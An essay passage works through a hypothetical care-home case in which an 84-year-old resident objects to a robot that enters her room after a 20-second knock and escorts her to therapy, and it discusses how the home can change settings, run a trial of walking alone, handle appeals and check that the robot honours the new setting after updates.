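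Suppose a retired baker of 84 lives on a ward with a robot like the one planned for the Swiss home. She got up at three in the morning for forty years and now likes to sleep late. At half past eight the robot knocks, waits 20 seconds and comes in to remind her about therapy at nine. After therapy it walks her back to her room, chatting. She wants it to come in only when she invites it, and she wants to have therapy later and walk back alone.

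A resident should be able to send the robot away immediately, by voice or with a button she can reach from bed. She shouldn't have to explain why first, because the robot would be standing over her while she did. The robot should also show, in large print, the name of someone who handles complaints, since a resident can hardly be expected to write to the manufacturer.

The ward manager looks up the rule and finds that the home chose the 20-second limit in case a resident was too ill to answer. That is a sensible worry, but a carer can check on the baker if she hasn't replied by nine. Otherwise, it is up to her whether a machine comes into her bedroom, so the manager changes the setting that day without needing a vote.

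The appointment is different, because other residents use the same therapist. The manager asks whether anyone would like to swap, and a man who wakes at six is glad to take the nine o'clock place. If nobody wanted it, the residents could take turns, or the therapist could explain why the early session has to stay.

The main dispute is over whether she should walk back alone. The carers are afraid she will fall, and they would have to look for her if she got lost. She says she has walked by herself all her life and that the robot makes her feel like a parcel. Her physiotherapist thinks her balance is fair. They agree on a two-week trial in which she carries a call button and the robot stays behind. They also agree beforehand that one stumble will not end the trial, so that the staff cannot stop it at the first excuse.

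If the manager had refused, the baker should have received the reason in writing and a date for reviewing the decision. She should also have been able to appeal to someone who neither bought the robot nor depends on it to cover a shift, such as an outside ombudsman. If she struggles to make her case, a friend or an advocate could make it for her. The home should not punish her for complaining by moving her to the end of the queue for help.

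Her complaint may matter to other residents too. If three more dislike the knock and the 20 seconds, the home should change the default and ask new residents about it when they arrive. Quieter residents will then benefit without having to complain.

The manager also has to check that the new setting works, because the models that Han and colleagues tested were poor at following requests that conflicted with their defaults. Once the menu says "wait for permission", someone needs to watch whether the robot waits outside the door. If it still goes in, the manufacturer needs to fix it, and the home's contract should require this and let the home keep the robot off the ward in the meantime. The manager should repeat the check after every software update, so that the baker doesn't find out about a new version by waking up to see the robot beside her bed.
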